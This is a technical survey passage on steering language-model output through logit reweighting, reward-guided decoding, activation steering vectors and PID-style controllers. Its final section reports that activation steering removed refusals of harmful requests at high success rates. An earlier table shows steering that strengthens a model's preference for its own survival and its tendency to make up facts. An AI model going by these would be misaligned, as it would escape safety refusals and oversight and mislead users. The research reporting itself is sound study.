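Although FUDGE changes only the logits, raters found 74% of its texts relevant to the topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's without draft selection, and rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent. In the same experiments, a simple form of weighted decoding often just repeated words from the topic's word list. These results suggest that earlier reweighting methods did badly because of what they scored.

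The predictions are still approximate. How a text continues depends on the model writing it, so a classifier trained on people's writing may misjudge what a particular model will write. Restricting the choice to 200 candidates can also exclude the token that the attribute requires. Yang and Klein therefore did not claim that every output would have the attribute. In their tests, FUDGE made translations modestly more formal.

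### GeDi: class-conditional models as classifiers

Without a shortlist of candidates, a classifier has to run 50,000 times for each token of text if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) scores the entire vocabulary in two runs. Three of CTRL's developers worked on it, and it uses the same method of taking a model trained with control codes and estimating how likely a code is given the text.

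A small model learns to generate text conditioned on one of two codes, such as "positive" and "negative". At each step, one run per code gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The program treats the two codes as equally likely beforehand and uses Bayes' rule to combine these probabilities with those of the earlier tokens, which are known from previous steps. This gives $p(c \mid x_{\le i})$, the probability that the text so far plus a given next token belongs to the desired code $c$. The program then multiplies the large model's probability for each token by $p(c \mid x_{\le i})^{\omega}$ and removes some of the tokens for which $p(c \mid x_{\le i})$ is low.

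The contrast between codes also removes unwanted tendencies learned in training. A model trained on film reviews, for example, tends to write about films whatever the prompt. Suppose the text so far is neutral and "cinematic" has a probability of 0.04 under both codes. Its class probability is then 0.5, so the method doesn't favor it over other neutral words. If "delightful" has a probability of 0.02 under "positive" and 0.002 under "negative", its class probability is 0.91. Krause and colleagues found that the small model alone continued the openings of book chapters as film reviews, but when it guided a larger GPT-2 model, the text still resembled a book and had the requested tone.

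In principle, GeDi, like FUDGE, estimates the probability that the completed text will belong to the class. It can do this with Bayes' rule because the probability of a partial text under a control code already accounts for all the ways the text could continue. In practice, Krause and colleagues departed from the rule in several ways. They divided the log-probabilities by the length of the text, which made generation more stable, and trained the small model partly as a classifier. They also recommended a large exponent, $\omega = 30$, which probably compensates for the division by length, since a single token late in a text barely changes the average.

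### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, dropped the step of computing a class probability. They trained one small language model, the expert, on text with the desired attribute, and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite attribute. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, the steered probabilities are

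$$\tilde p = \operatorname{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \tilde p \propto p \left(\frac{p^+}{p^-}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose three tokens have logits $(2, 1, 0)$ under the base model, $(1, 1.5, 0)$ under a small expert model and $(2, 0.5, 0)$ under a small anti-expert model. Subtracting the anti-expert logits from the expert logits gives $(-1, 1, 0)$. Adding this difference to the base logits once gives $(1, 2, 0)$, and adding it twice gives $(0, 3, 0)$.

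| Token | Steered logit, α = 1 | Steered logit, α = 2 | Probability, α = 0 | Probability, α = 1 | Probability, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

At $\alpha = 1$ the first two tokens swap probabilities, and at $\alpha = 2$ the second has almost all of the probability. The third token's probability then falls by half, even though the two small models score it equally, because the probabilities must sum to 1.

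Before adding the difference, the program removes every token whose probability under the base model is too low. The experts can then reorder the remaining tokens but cannot restore a removed one, whatever the value of $\alpha$. This protects fluency and shrinks the reachable set.

For sentiment, each small model needed fewer than 5,000 film reviews and at most a few minutes of training. With neutral openings, unsteered GPT-2 produced positive text half the time and DExperts did so 94% of the time. Liu and colleagues also ran PPLM on a sample of these openings, and it reached only 53%. This is much weaker than PPLM's original result, but they had not selected the best drafts. They also could not tune PPLM's settings for sentiment because it was too slow, so the test probably understates what it can do.

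Both small models in DExperts, the expert and the anti-expert, contributed to its performance. On openings that GPT-2 always continued negatively, DExperts made 36% of continuations positive. When the base model replaced the expert, leaving only the anti-expert, the figure was 4%. Steering away from negative text doesn't necessarily produce positive text, because much of the remaining text is neutral.

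### Cost, access and typical failures

Some of these methods slow down generation much more than others. The table compares each method's time per text or token with the unsteered model's, using measurements by Krause and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Access to the base model | Extra work for each token | Time relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted decoding | Logits | Add a bonus to listed words | Not measured |
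| PPLM | Weights and activations | Several runs forwards and backwards through the large model | 52 and 270 times |
| FUDGE | Logits | A small classifier on 200 candidates | Not measured in these tests |
| GeDi | Logits | Two runs of a smaller model | 1.6 and 2.9 times |
| DExperts | Logits | One run each of two smaller models | 2.0 to 3.6 times |

GeDi's two figures differ partly because Krause and colleagues guided a base model about twice as large, so the guide added relatively less. Yang and Klein reported that FUDGE took 15 minutes to generate 420 texts, while PPLM took a few hours. Methods that work on logits normally require all the models to share a vocabulary, because otherwise their scores refer to different tokens.

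Weighted decoding is the most short-sighted method because it scores each word with little regard for how the sentence will continue. PPLM's sentiment classifier uses only the text so far and an estimate of one further token. A review that begins "I expected to hate this" may end in praise, but a classifier steering toward positive sentiment will push the model away from that opening. FUDGE trains its classifier to predict from unfinished text whether the complete text will have the desired attribute, though predictions from a few tokens are inevitably uncertain.

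Every method loses fluency when the strength is high enough. For sentiment, Liu and colleagues chose $\alpha = 3.2$ because higher values reduced fluency further and added little sentiment. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text, so lower values count as more fluent. Perplexity was 29 for unsteered GPT-2, about 46 for DExperts, and 142 for PPLM because some of its texts were degenerate. Perplexity can miss failures. In Yang and Klein's topic experiments, the two methods that kept repeating the word list had lower perplexity than unsteered GPT-2, since repetition is easy to predict.

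These programs recompute their adjustment from the text so far, so they use feedback in the broad sense, but they never compare a measured value with a requested one. A user who wants a sentiment score of 0.7 can't request it directly and has to try different strengths until the texts average about 0.7. Liu and colleagues found that the average changed smoothly with the strength $\alpha$, which makes this search feasible, though individual texts can still score far from the average.

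### Classifier-free guidance: the prompt as the attribute

Training a classifier or an expert for each attribute is unnecessary if a prompt can describe it. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took over a technique from image generation in which the model serves as its own attribute model. They started from $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\gamma}$, where $c$ is now a prompt. By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, and a language model can compute both of these by running with and without the prompt. Substituting gives, for each token,

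$$\log \hat p(x_i) = \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c) - \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\big].$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary prompting, and larger values amplify the prompt's effect. If the prompt raises a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.2, then at $\gamma = 1.5$ its weight is $0.2 \times 4^{0.5} = 0.4$ before rescaling. A token with probability 0.2 with or without the prompt keeps its weight of 0.2. This is the DExperts formula with the unprompted model as both base and anti-expert, and the prompted model as the expert.

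In one demonstration, a small chatbot answered a question about the Cambridge Analytica scandal under a system prompt that called for enthusiasm. Its ordinary reply was a dry summary, but with $\gamma = 5$ the reply began "Oh my goodness!" and still explained the scandal. The unprompted run can also use a negative prompt, which describes what to move away from. In a blind comparison, people preferred the guided chatbot's replies 75% of the time.

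Guidance nearly doubles the computation, since each token needs two runs of the model. Sanchez and colleagues found that it improved scores on many standard tests about as much as doubling the model's size. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA's score rose from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, but fell from 56.0% to 52.7% on trivia questions. In arithmetic tasks, stronger guidance kept answers in the proper format but made more of them wrong. Guidance makes a model follow the prompt's wording more closely, which is more useful for controlling tone than for recalling facts.

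### Proxy-tuning: borrowing another model's training

An expert can also represent a whole style of behaviour instead of a single attribute. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the DExperts formula with $\alpha = 1$ to a small model before and after instruction tuning. The difference between the two versions' logits approximates what the tuning changed, and the method adds this difference to the logits of a large untuned model. With Llama 2, each small model had 7 billion weights and the large model had 70 billion.

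Averaged over five tests, the steered model closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-weight model and the version that its developer had tuned directly, but results varied widely between tests. On open-ended instructions, the steered model's win rate was 88.0%, against 90.4% for the directly tuned version. On school arithmetic problems, the untuned model answered 9.6% correctly, the steered model 32.0%, and the directly tuned version 51.8%, so steering closed only about half of the gap. The steered model was more truthful than the directly tuned version on a set of misleading questions. Liu and colleagues suggested that adjusting logits may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages.

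Their experiments on specific tasks show that this adjustment can transfer even an unusual answer format. The small expert had learned to put its final answer after four hash signs, which an untuned model would rarely do, and the steered large models did so in more than 99.7% of their answers. Steering was less useful for programming, where a steered 13-billion-parameter model scored below the small expert alone, with 65.7% versus 68.9% on one test and 42.8% versus 53.6% on another.

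Proxy-tuning originally required the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's token predictions into predictions of the next byte, a unit of text that all models share. In its experiments, a tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 1B steered an untuned Llama 3.1 8B. The combination consistently did better than either the untuned Llama or the tuned OLMo 2 alone.

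### Reward-guided decoding

Since 2024, much of the work in this line has used a reward model, which scores how good a response is according to people's preferences. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule for methods that act on single tokens:

$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\,r(x, y_{\le t}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed language model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the reward and $w$ its weight. If the reward is $\log p(a \mid x, y_{\le t})$, this is Bayes' rule with a strength setting, so the old difficulties return. The reward model has to judge an unfinished response, and someone has to choose $w$. The paper's own contribution concerns the second difficulty. When a response should be helpful but must also satisfy a safety limit, its method calculates how to trade one against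 the other, in place of manual tuning.

One solution to the first difficulty resembles GeDi. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a language model as its reward model, which scores every possible next token at once. The method multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the reward model's probability raised to a power. A small reward model can thus guide a model that would be too expensive to train.

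*LLMdoctor* (2026) points out that earlier methods of obtaining such token scores may credit the wrong tokens. People usually compare whole responses, and these methods train a model to spread that single judgment over hundreds of tokens. LLMdoctor instead derives a reward for each token from variations in the large model's behaviour on preference data. It uses these rewards to train a small "doctor" model, which guides the large "patient" model during decoding.

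PPLM computed gradients at every token, whereas *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model's gradients only at a few positions where the language model is uncertain about the next token. At those positions, the method inserts extra tokens chosen to push the text towards a higher reward. It builds on a 2025 observation that models are most likely to go wrong at uncertain tokens.

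### Can users still reach the logits?

Most of these methods need the probabilities of all or many candidate tokens. People who run an open model on their own computers have access to these probabilities. Customers of commercial models get only the ones the provider returns, and providers often return none for their newest models.

Partial access to a model's token probabilities used to be enough for some purposes. In 2021, OpenAI returned the log-probabilities of GPT-3's 100 most likely tokens, and with these DExperts reduced toxicity about as well as it had with GPT-2. The 2024 proxy-tuning experiments had only the top five for GPT-3.5, but using small Llama 2 models as guides still improved its answers about recent events.

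According to OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, the API can return up to 20 log-probabilities per token. Its "logit_bias" setting is the simplest form of weighted decoding. The user chooses tokens and a number between −100 and 100 to add to each one's logit, where −100 should ban the token and 100 should force it. These numbers stay fixed for the whole request, so a method that recalculates its adjustment at every token would need a new request for each token.

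The page notes that support varies, especially for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to an error message quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In January 2026, the developer who started another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after switching reasoning off. OpenAI's *Model guidance* states that customers can still switch it off for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the restriction on reasoning still applies, the last two return no log-probabilities.

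Google withdrew log-probabilities from its 3.X Gemini models within about a year of introducing the feature. Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025, in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had worked for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had started failing. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer posting as J_Kvt asked whether this was a fault and was told that it was intended and applied to all 3.X models.

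Providers can still steer decoding on a customer's behalf. OpenAI, for example, offers a setting that guarantees output in a format the customer specifies. The usual method is to set the probability of every token that would break the format to zero. This works for rules a program can check token by token, such as matching brackets, but no comparable rule determines whether the next token will make a letter too informal.

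## Adding steering vectors to a model's activations

A steering vector is a change to a model's activations that is calculated once and can then be reused with any prompt, whereas PPLM had to calculate a new change for every token. To get formal text, for example, a program subtracts the model's average activations on informal texts from its average activations on formal texts, then adds the difference to the activations while the model writes. This requires access to the activations, which providers of commercial models generally don't give their customers.

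### The basic recipe

A developer first chooses a layer, usually near the middle of the model. The model reads a set of texts with the attribute, and a program records the activation vector at one position in each, such as the last token. The program does the same for texts without the attribute, averages each set and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} h_i^{+} \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} h_j^{-}.$$

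During generation, the program replaces the activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength, and the remaining layers run as usual. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the attribute.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Three formal texts give $(3,1)$, $(4,3)$ and $(5,2)$, which average $(4,2)$. Three informal texts give $(1,0)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,1)$, which average $(2,1)$. The steering vector is the formal average minus the informal average, $(4,2) - (2,1) = (2,1)$. If a new prompt produces the activation $(1,3)$, a strength of 1 moves it to $(3,4)$, a strength of 0.5 to $(2,\,3.5)$, and a strength of −1 to $(-1,2)$.

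If we could add any vector, we could reach every activation at that layer by adding the target minus the current activation. With $v$ fixed, only the strength can vary, so the reachable activations form a straight line in a space of perhaps several thousand dimensions.

### From single sentences to general attributes

The earliest experiments tested what a model could be made to write by adding any vector at all. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) used recurrent networks, an older design that updates a running summary of the text at each word. For each of 100 news sentences, they searched for one vector that, when added at every step, would make the model reproduce the sentence. With a vector of 4,096 numbers, their largest model reproduced at least 99% of tokens correctly. Longer sentences were harder, and the model rarely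 recovered after one wrong word.

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, repeated this with the smallest GPT-2 and sentences of up to 128 tokens. Adding a vector of 768 numbers in the middle layers made the model reproduce the sentences perfectly, or nearly perfectly if the vector was added only at the first step. Adding it to the input embeddings gave a BLEU score of 34 out of 100, and adding it just before the final matrix gave 7. A vector added before the final matrix changes a given token's logit by the same amount at every step, much like OpenAI's "logit_bias" setting, so it can make a sentence's words more likely but can't put them in order.

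Each of these vectors was specific to one sentence. To change sentiment, Subramani and colleagues averaged the vectors for 100 positive reviews and for 100 negative reviews, then added the difference between the two averages to the vector of a new sentence. "The taste is excellent!" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1. At 1.5 it became "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2 it became "the taste is unpleasant."

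Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained a steering vector without a search. Their method, activation addition, takes a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer. It then adds a multiple of the difference to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. GPT-2 XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". This is a favourable example, since the researchers tried various pairs and showed the most convincing of three completions.

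Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of the model's texts that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. For other topics, steering at a strength of 2 raised the share of relevant texts by only 5 to 20 percentage points, and it did not raise the share for "art". When LLaMA-3 8B had to continue negative film reviews positively, steering raised its success rate from 42% to 67%, but also raised perplexity from 6.1 to 15.2.

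A single pair of prompts also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the attribute. To cancel such differences, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over many pairs, often hundreds, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The two prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the final letter, A or B, which selected either an answer that showed the behaviour or one that did not. They recorded activations at that letter and added the average difference to the activations at every position after the user's prompt.

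They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, with 50 new questions for each. For four of these behaviours, the table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-weight model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Making up facts | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring its own survival | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
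| Agreeing with the user (sycophancy) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Sycophancy was the exception, since adding its vector slightly lowered the score. For five of the seven behaviours, adding the vector raised the score further when a system prompt already asked for the behaviour. Although the vectors came from questions with one-letter answers, they also steered open-ended answers.

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that steering hardly affected general knowledge. On two-choice knowledge questions, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing would score 0.50, however, so in the worst case steering cut the model's margin over guessing by nearly half.

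### Do attributes correspond to directions?

Adding the same vector for every input makes sense only if an attribute corresponds to roughly the same direction everywhere in activation space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that models represent all features as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some this way. Known counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because a failure for one feature or model doesn't rule out linear representation in others.

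Whether a feature appears to be stored along a direction can also depend on how researchers define it. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear classifier reading the activations distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers labeled pieces as the current player's or the opponent's instead.

Successful steering shows that moving activations along a direction changes the output. Turner and colleagues considered this stronger support for the hypothesis than classifiers that only read activations. But success at moderate strengths does not show that the whole range of an attribute lies on a line, because a short step along a straight line would also work if the range followed a gentle curve.

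Some features lie on curves. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop, with Monday next to both Sunday and Tuesday. On a perfect circle with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday is 22% of the radius from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved the model's activation from one day to another, either along the straight line or along a curve fitted through the average activation for each day. Along the curve, the model's most probable answer passed through the days in between, whereas along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours and some of it went to unrelated words.

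They measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention. For weekdays, months, letters and ages, the probabilities strayed 2.6 to 3.0 times as far along the straight path as along the curved one. They also searched for activations that would make the answers change in the natural order. The resulting paths followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, although the match was much weaker for ages than for the other three tasks.

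Both paths end at the same activation, so this result concerns the values in between. Those values matter to a user who wants a formality of 0.3, but may not matter to one who only wants more formality. The tasks were unusually suitable for curves because weekdays and ages have a known order and each question has one right answer. To fit a curve for an attribute such as politeness, a developer would need examples from the whole range.

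Whether a curve is worth fitting depends on how sharply the activations bend. On artificial data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the advantage of nonlinear steering grew with the curvature. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that straight and curved paths between pairs of personas nearly coincided where the surface was flat, but that other straight paths crossed regions containing no observed personas. A curved representation can still have a useful straight direction. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) describes earlier work reporting that models store numbers on curves but compare their sizes along straight directions.

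### Choosing the strength

Too little strength has no visible effect, as with the review that stayed positive, and too much ruins the text. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explained this with a simplified model in which a single matrix turns the activation into logits. Let $M(z)$ be how much higher the log-probability of token $z$ is, on average, after texts with the attribute than after texts without it. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, steering changes the probability of each token to

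$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}.$$

This is the DExperts formula with the expert and anti-expert replaced by averages of the model's own predictions. The table applies it to three possible next words, using invented numbers.

| Next word | $M$ | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| lovely | 2 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
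| love | 3 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

As the strength increases, "lovely" first becomes more likely, then less likely as "love", which has the highest $M$, replaces it. At high strengths the model would write "love" at almost every step, even where it didn't fit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way, and that tokens unrelated to the attribute peak at lower strengths than related ones. At intermediate strengths, therefore, the text shows the attribute and still has some variety. Because the peaks depend on the context, a strength that suits one prompt may be wrong for another. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

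Output quality may start to fall well before the steered attribute peaks. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 on many traits. Most traits became more pronounced up to a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A few formatting or style traits did benefit from stronger steering.

Even at a strength that works well on average, the same vector can help with one input and do harm with another. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 36 multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions. In the two-dimensional example, every formal text differs from its informal partner by $(2,1)$. Two pairs with differences of $(6,1)$ and $(-2,1)$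 would have the same average, but adding that average would move the second pair's informal text away from its formal partner along the first coordinate.

Steering also worked better when the two sets of activations overlapped less along the steering vector. Braun concluded that vectors fail when a linear direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The correlations fit that explanation, but datasets that mix several behaviours under one label could also produce them. Either way, a developer can check both properties before steering.

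Other researchers vary the steering strength. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that steer only the first few tokens or let the strength decay, which limits the damage to later text. These schedules are fixed in advance. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) instead measures how closely the prompt's activation already matches the desired behaviour, and steers less when the match is close.

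### Can a prompt reach a steered state?

Turner and colleagues speculated that steering might bring out abilities that no prompt can. They imagined a model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Such a model might contain everything needed for eloquent mathematics but never write any, because it had learned that eloquence and mathematics don't occur together. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved the related claim that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt can produce.

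Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if their length is unlimited. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and position. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore a countable set of points in a continuous space. This set has zero volume, so adding a random vector to one of these activations has zero probability of producing another.

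Real steering vectors come from the same model's activations, so they are not random. Mishra and colleagues therefore treated the distance between a steered activation and the activation of some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. For common model designs this function is analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, just as $\sin x$ is zero only at isolated points. They constructed weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first case. A randomly initialized model therefore has zero probability of an exact match, and an earlier result on injectivity extends this to trained models. Since there are only countably many prompts, the probability of a match with any of them is still zero.

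The theorem requires at least two texts in each set because activation addition with a single pair can exactly reproduce the activation of a real text. For example, if the vector is "Love" minus "Hate" and the prompt is "Hate", a strength of 1 produces the activation of "Love". For such cases, Mishra and colleagues proved in another theorem that even if someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one position, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

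The researchers tested the claim on Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B, with ten prompts for each of two steering vectors. An algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched, and moved on to the next position. With ordinary activations, it recovered the original prompts. With steered activations, it found no match for even the first token of any prompt in any model. When the researchers had it pick the nearest token at each position instead, it usually returned the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and the models responded to that prompt as they would without steering.

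This search covered only prompts of the same length as the original, so it gives little evidence about whether longer prompts might lead to a similar state. The theorem doesn't settle that question either, because a countable set can still have members arbitrarily close to every point. No fraction equals $\sqrt{2}$, for example, but there are fractions as close to it as we like. If prompt length is limited, there must be gaps between the reachable activations, but the proof does not show how wide they are. Mishra and colleagues left this for future work.

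The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. As with soft prompts, rounding leaves only finitely many possible vectors, and long enough text prompts outnumber them, so a counting argument can't rule out an exact match at a single position on a real computer. However, the search failed in the same way on a version of Llama with heavily rounded weights.

Some evidence suggests that prompts and steering vectors act on activations in similar ways. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave six models the same texts or images with different instructions, such as naming a story's topic or its emotion. They looked for a single rule that would turn the activations under one instruction into those under the other. Adding a constant vector, as steering does, and then rotating and uniformly rescaling the activations explained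 much of the change. However, they needed a general linear map, which can also stretch and mix coordinates, to come close to the new arrangement of the activations. A steering vector may therefore imitate part of what an instruction does, though they did not measure how close a steered state comes to one that a prompt can produce.

Most users care more about a model's text than its activations. Prompts and added vectors are control inputs that reach different sets of activations, but many different activations lead to the same most probable token. Mishra and colleagues sometimes wrote that no prompt can reproduce steered behaviour, which goes further than their theorem about activations. In one of their own tests, Llama-3.2-1B copied a steered reply word for word when the prompt contained it, although the activations differed, as the theorem predicts.

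Bhargava and colleagues limited prompt length partly to exclude this kind of copying. Turner and colleagues' speculation is likewise interesting only for prompts that don't contain the answer, and no one has proved that steering can produce a text that none of those prompts can produce.

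## Feedback controllers inside the model

A steering vector of fixed strength shifts every activation by the same amount, including those that already show the desired attribute. A feedback controller first measures the activation, then uses that measurement to set the size of the shift. Engineers have many methods for designing such controllers, but they require a process that unfolds over time, with something to measure and something to change at each step.

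### What counts as a time step

Amo Alonso and Pavone arrange the nested loops described earlier along four axes, listed here from the innermost to the outermost.

| Axis | One step | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The next position in the text, within one layer | The information carried over from earlier positions |
| Depth | One layer | The activations |
| Generation | One new token | The text so far |
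| Interaction | One exchange with a user or another outside system | The conversation |

The controllers in this section work along the depth and generation axes, where a program can read the activations and change them directly. On the interaction axis, a controller can only send messages and score the replies, as the template in *GenCtrl* did. On the token axis, Amo Alonso and Pavone mainly discuss choices a designer makes before training, such as how quickly a layer forgets earlier tokens.

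Let $h_\ell$ be the activations after layer $\ell$, and $F_{\ell+1}$ the next layer. A controller on the depth axis adds an input $u_\ell$ before the next layer runs:

$$h_{\ell+1} = F_{\ell+1}\big(h_\ell + u_\ell(h_\ell)\big).$$

Because $u_\ell$ depends on $h_\ell$, the program needs a sensor and an actuator. The sensor estimates the attribute from the activations, and the actuator turns a desired change in that estimate into a change in the activations.

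Many results in control theory describe where a system eventually settles, but a controller that takes one step per layer has only a few dozen steps in a typical language model before the process starts again for the next token. A controller that needs a hundred steps to settle is therefore of little use.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

The most widely used controller in industry works from the error, the target value minus the measured one. Its proportional term pushes in proportion to the current error. Suppose the error starts at 4, the controller removes half of it at each step, and a constant disturbance adds 1:

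$$e(k+1) = e(k) - 0.5\,e(k) + 1.$$

The error falls to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and settles at 2, where the controller removes as much as the disturbance adds. A higher gain reduces this remaining error but can't eliminate it. A gain of 1 leaves an error of 1, and a gain of 1.5 leaves 0.67 after swinging back and forth.

An integral term also responds to the sum of all past errors, so it keeps growing as long as any error remains. With an integral gain of 0.1, the rule becomes

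$$e(k+1) = e(k) - 0.5\,e(k) - 0.1\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e(j) + 1.$$

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 4 | 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 2.13 | 2.03 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| With integral term | 4 | 3 | 2.10 | 1.35 | 0.77 | 0.05 | −0.26 | −0.04 |

The error now goes to zero. It first overshoots to −0.26 because the sum built up during the early steps takes time to shrink. The sum ends at 10, where the integral term exactly cancels the disturbance.

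A derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and slows the error's fall when it is falling quickly. This often reduces overshoot, but in this example a derivative gain of 0.2 would increase the overshoot to −0.38, because slowing the early fall gives the sum more time to grow.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, applied this scheme to a model's layers. Their error $r_k$ is the usual difference between average activations at layer $k$ on texts with and without the desired attribute. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of it, so they read it as proportional control. Their method, PID steering, adds the other two terms:

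$$u_k = P\,r_k + I\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + D\,(r_k - r_{k-1}),$$

where $P$, $I$ and $D$ are the gains of the three terms.

The disturbance in their analysis is whatever a linear description of the average misses, such as differences between individual texts. They proved that proportional steering leaves an error when the disturbance is constant, and that the integral term removes the part of that error that an input can reach through the next layer. The rest remains because the input can't reach it, as with the second coordinate of the diagonal system in the first section. They also proved that a derivative term does not increase the first overshoot, as they define it.

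Under proportional control, the error levelled off above zero across the layers of both an untrained 150-layer model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding the integral term brought the error to zero after a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced that overshoot.

The gains in the generated text were smaller. On 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, PID steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama3-8B. The best proportional method reached 0.68% and 1.21%, respectively. For Gemma2-2B, the difference between the two methods is about two texts in a thousand, less than the variation between runs. Most of the reduction therefore came from steering itself rather than from the integral and derivative terms.

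The extra terms also helped with a second task, stopping models from refusing harmful requests. Compared with ordinary steering, PID steering raised the success rate from 90.4% to 92.7% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 74.0% to 79.8% for Gemma2-27B. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the three gains, the integral gain mattered most. Toxicity in Gemma2-2B fell sharply as that gain rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. Large integral gains made results erratic when the proportional gain was small, and a small derivative gain made the results steadier.

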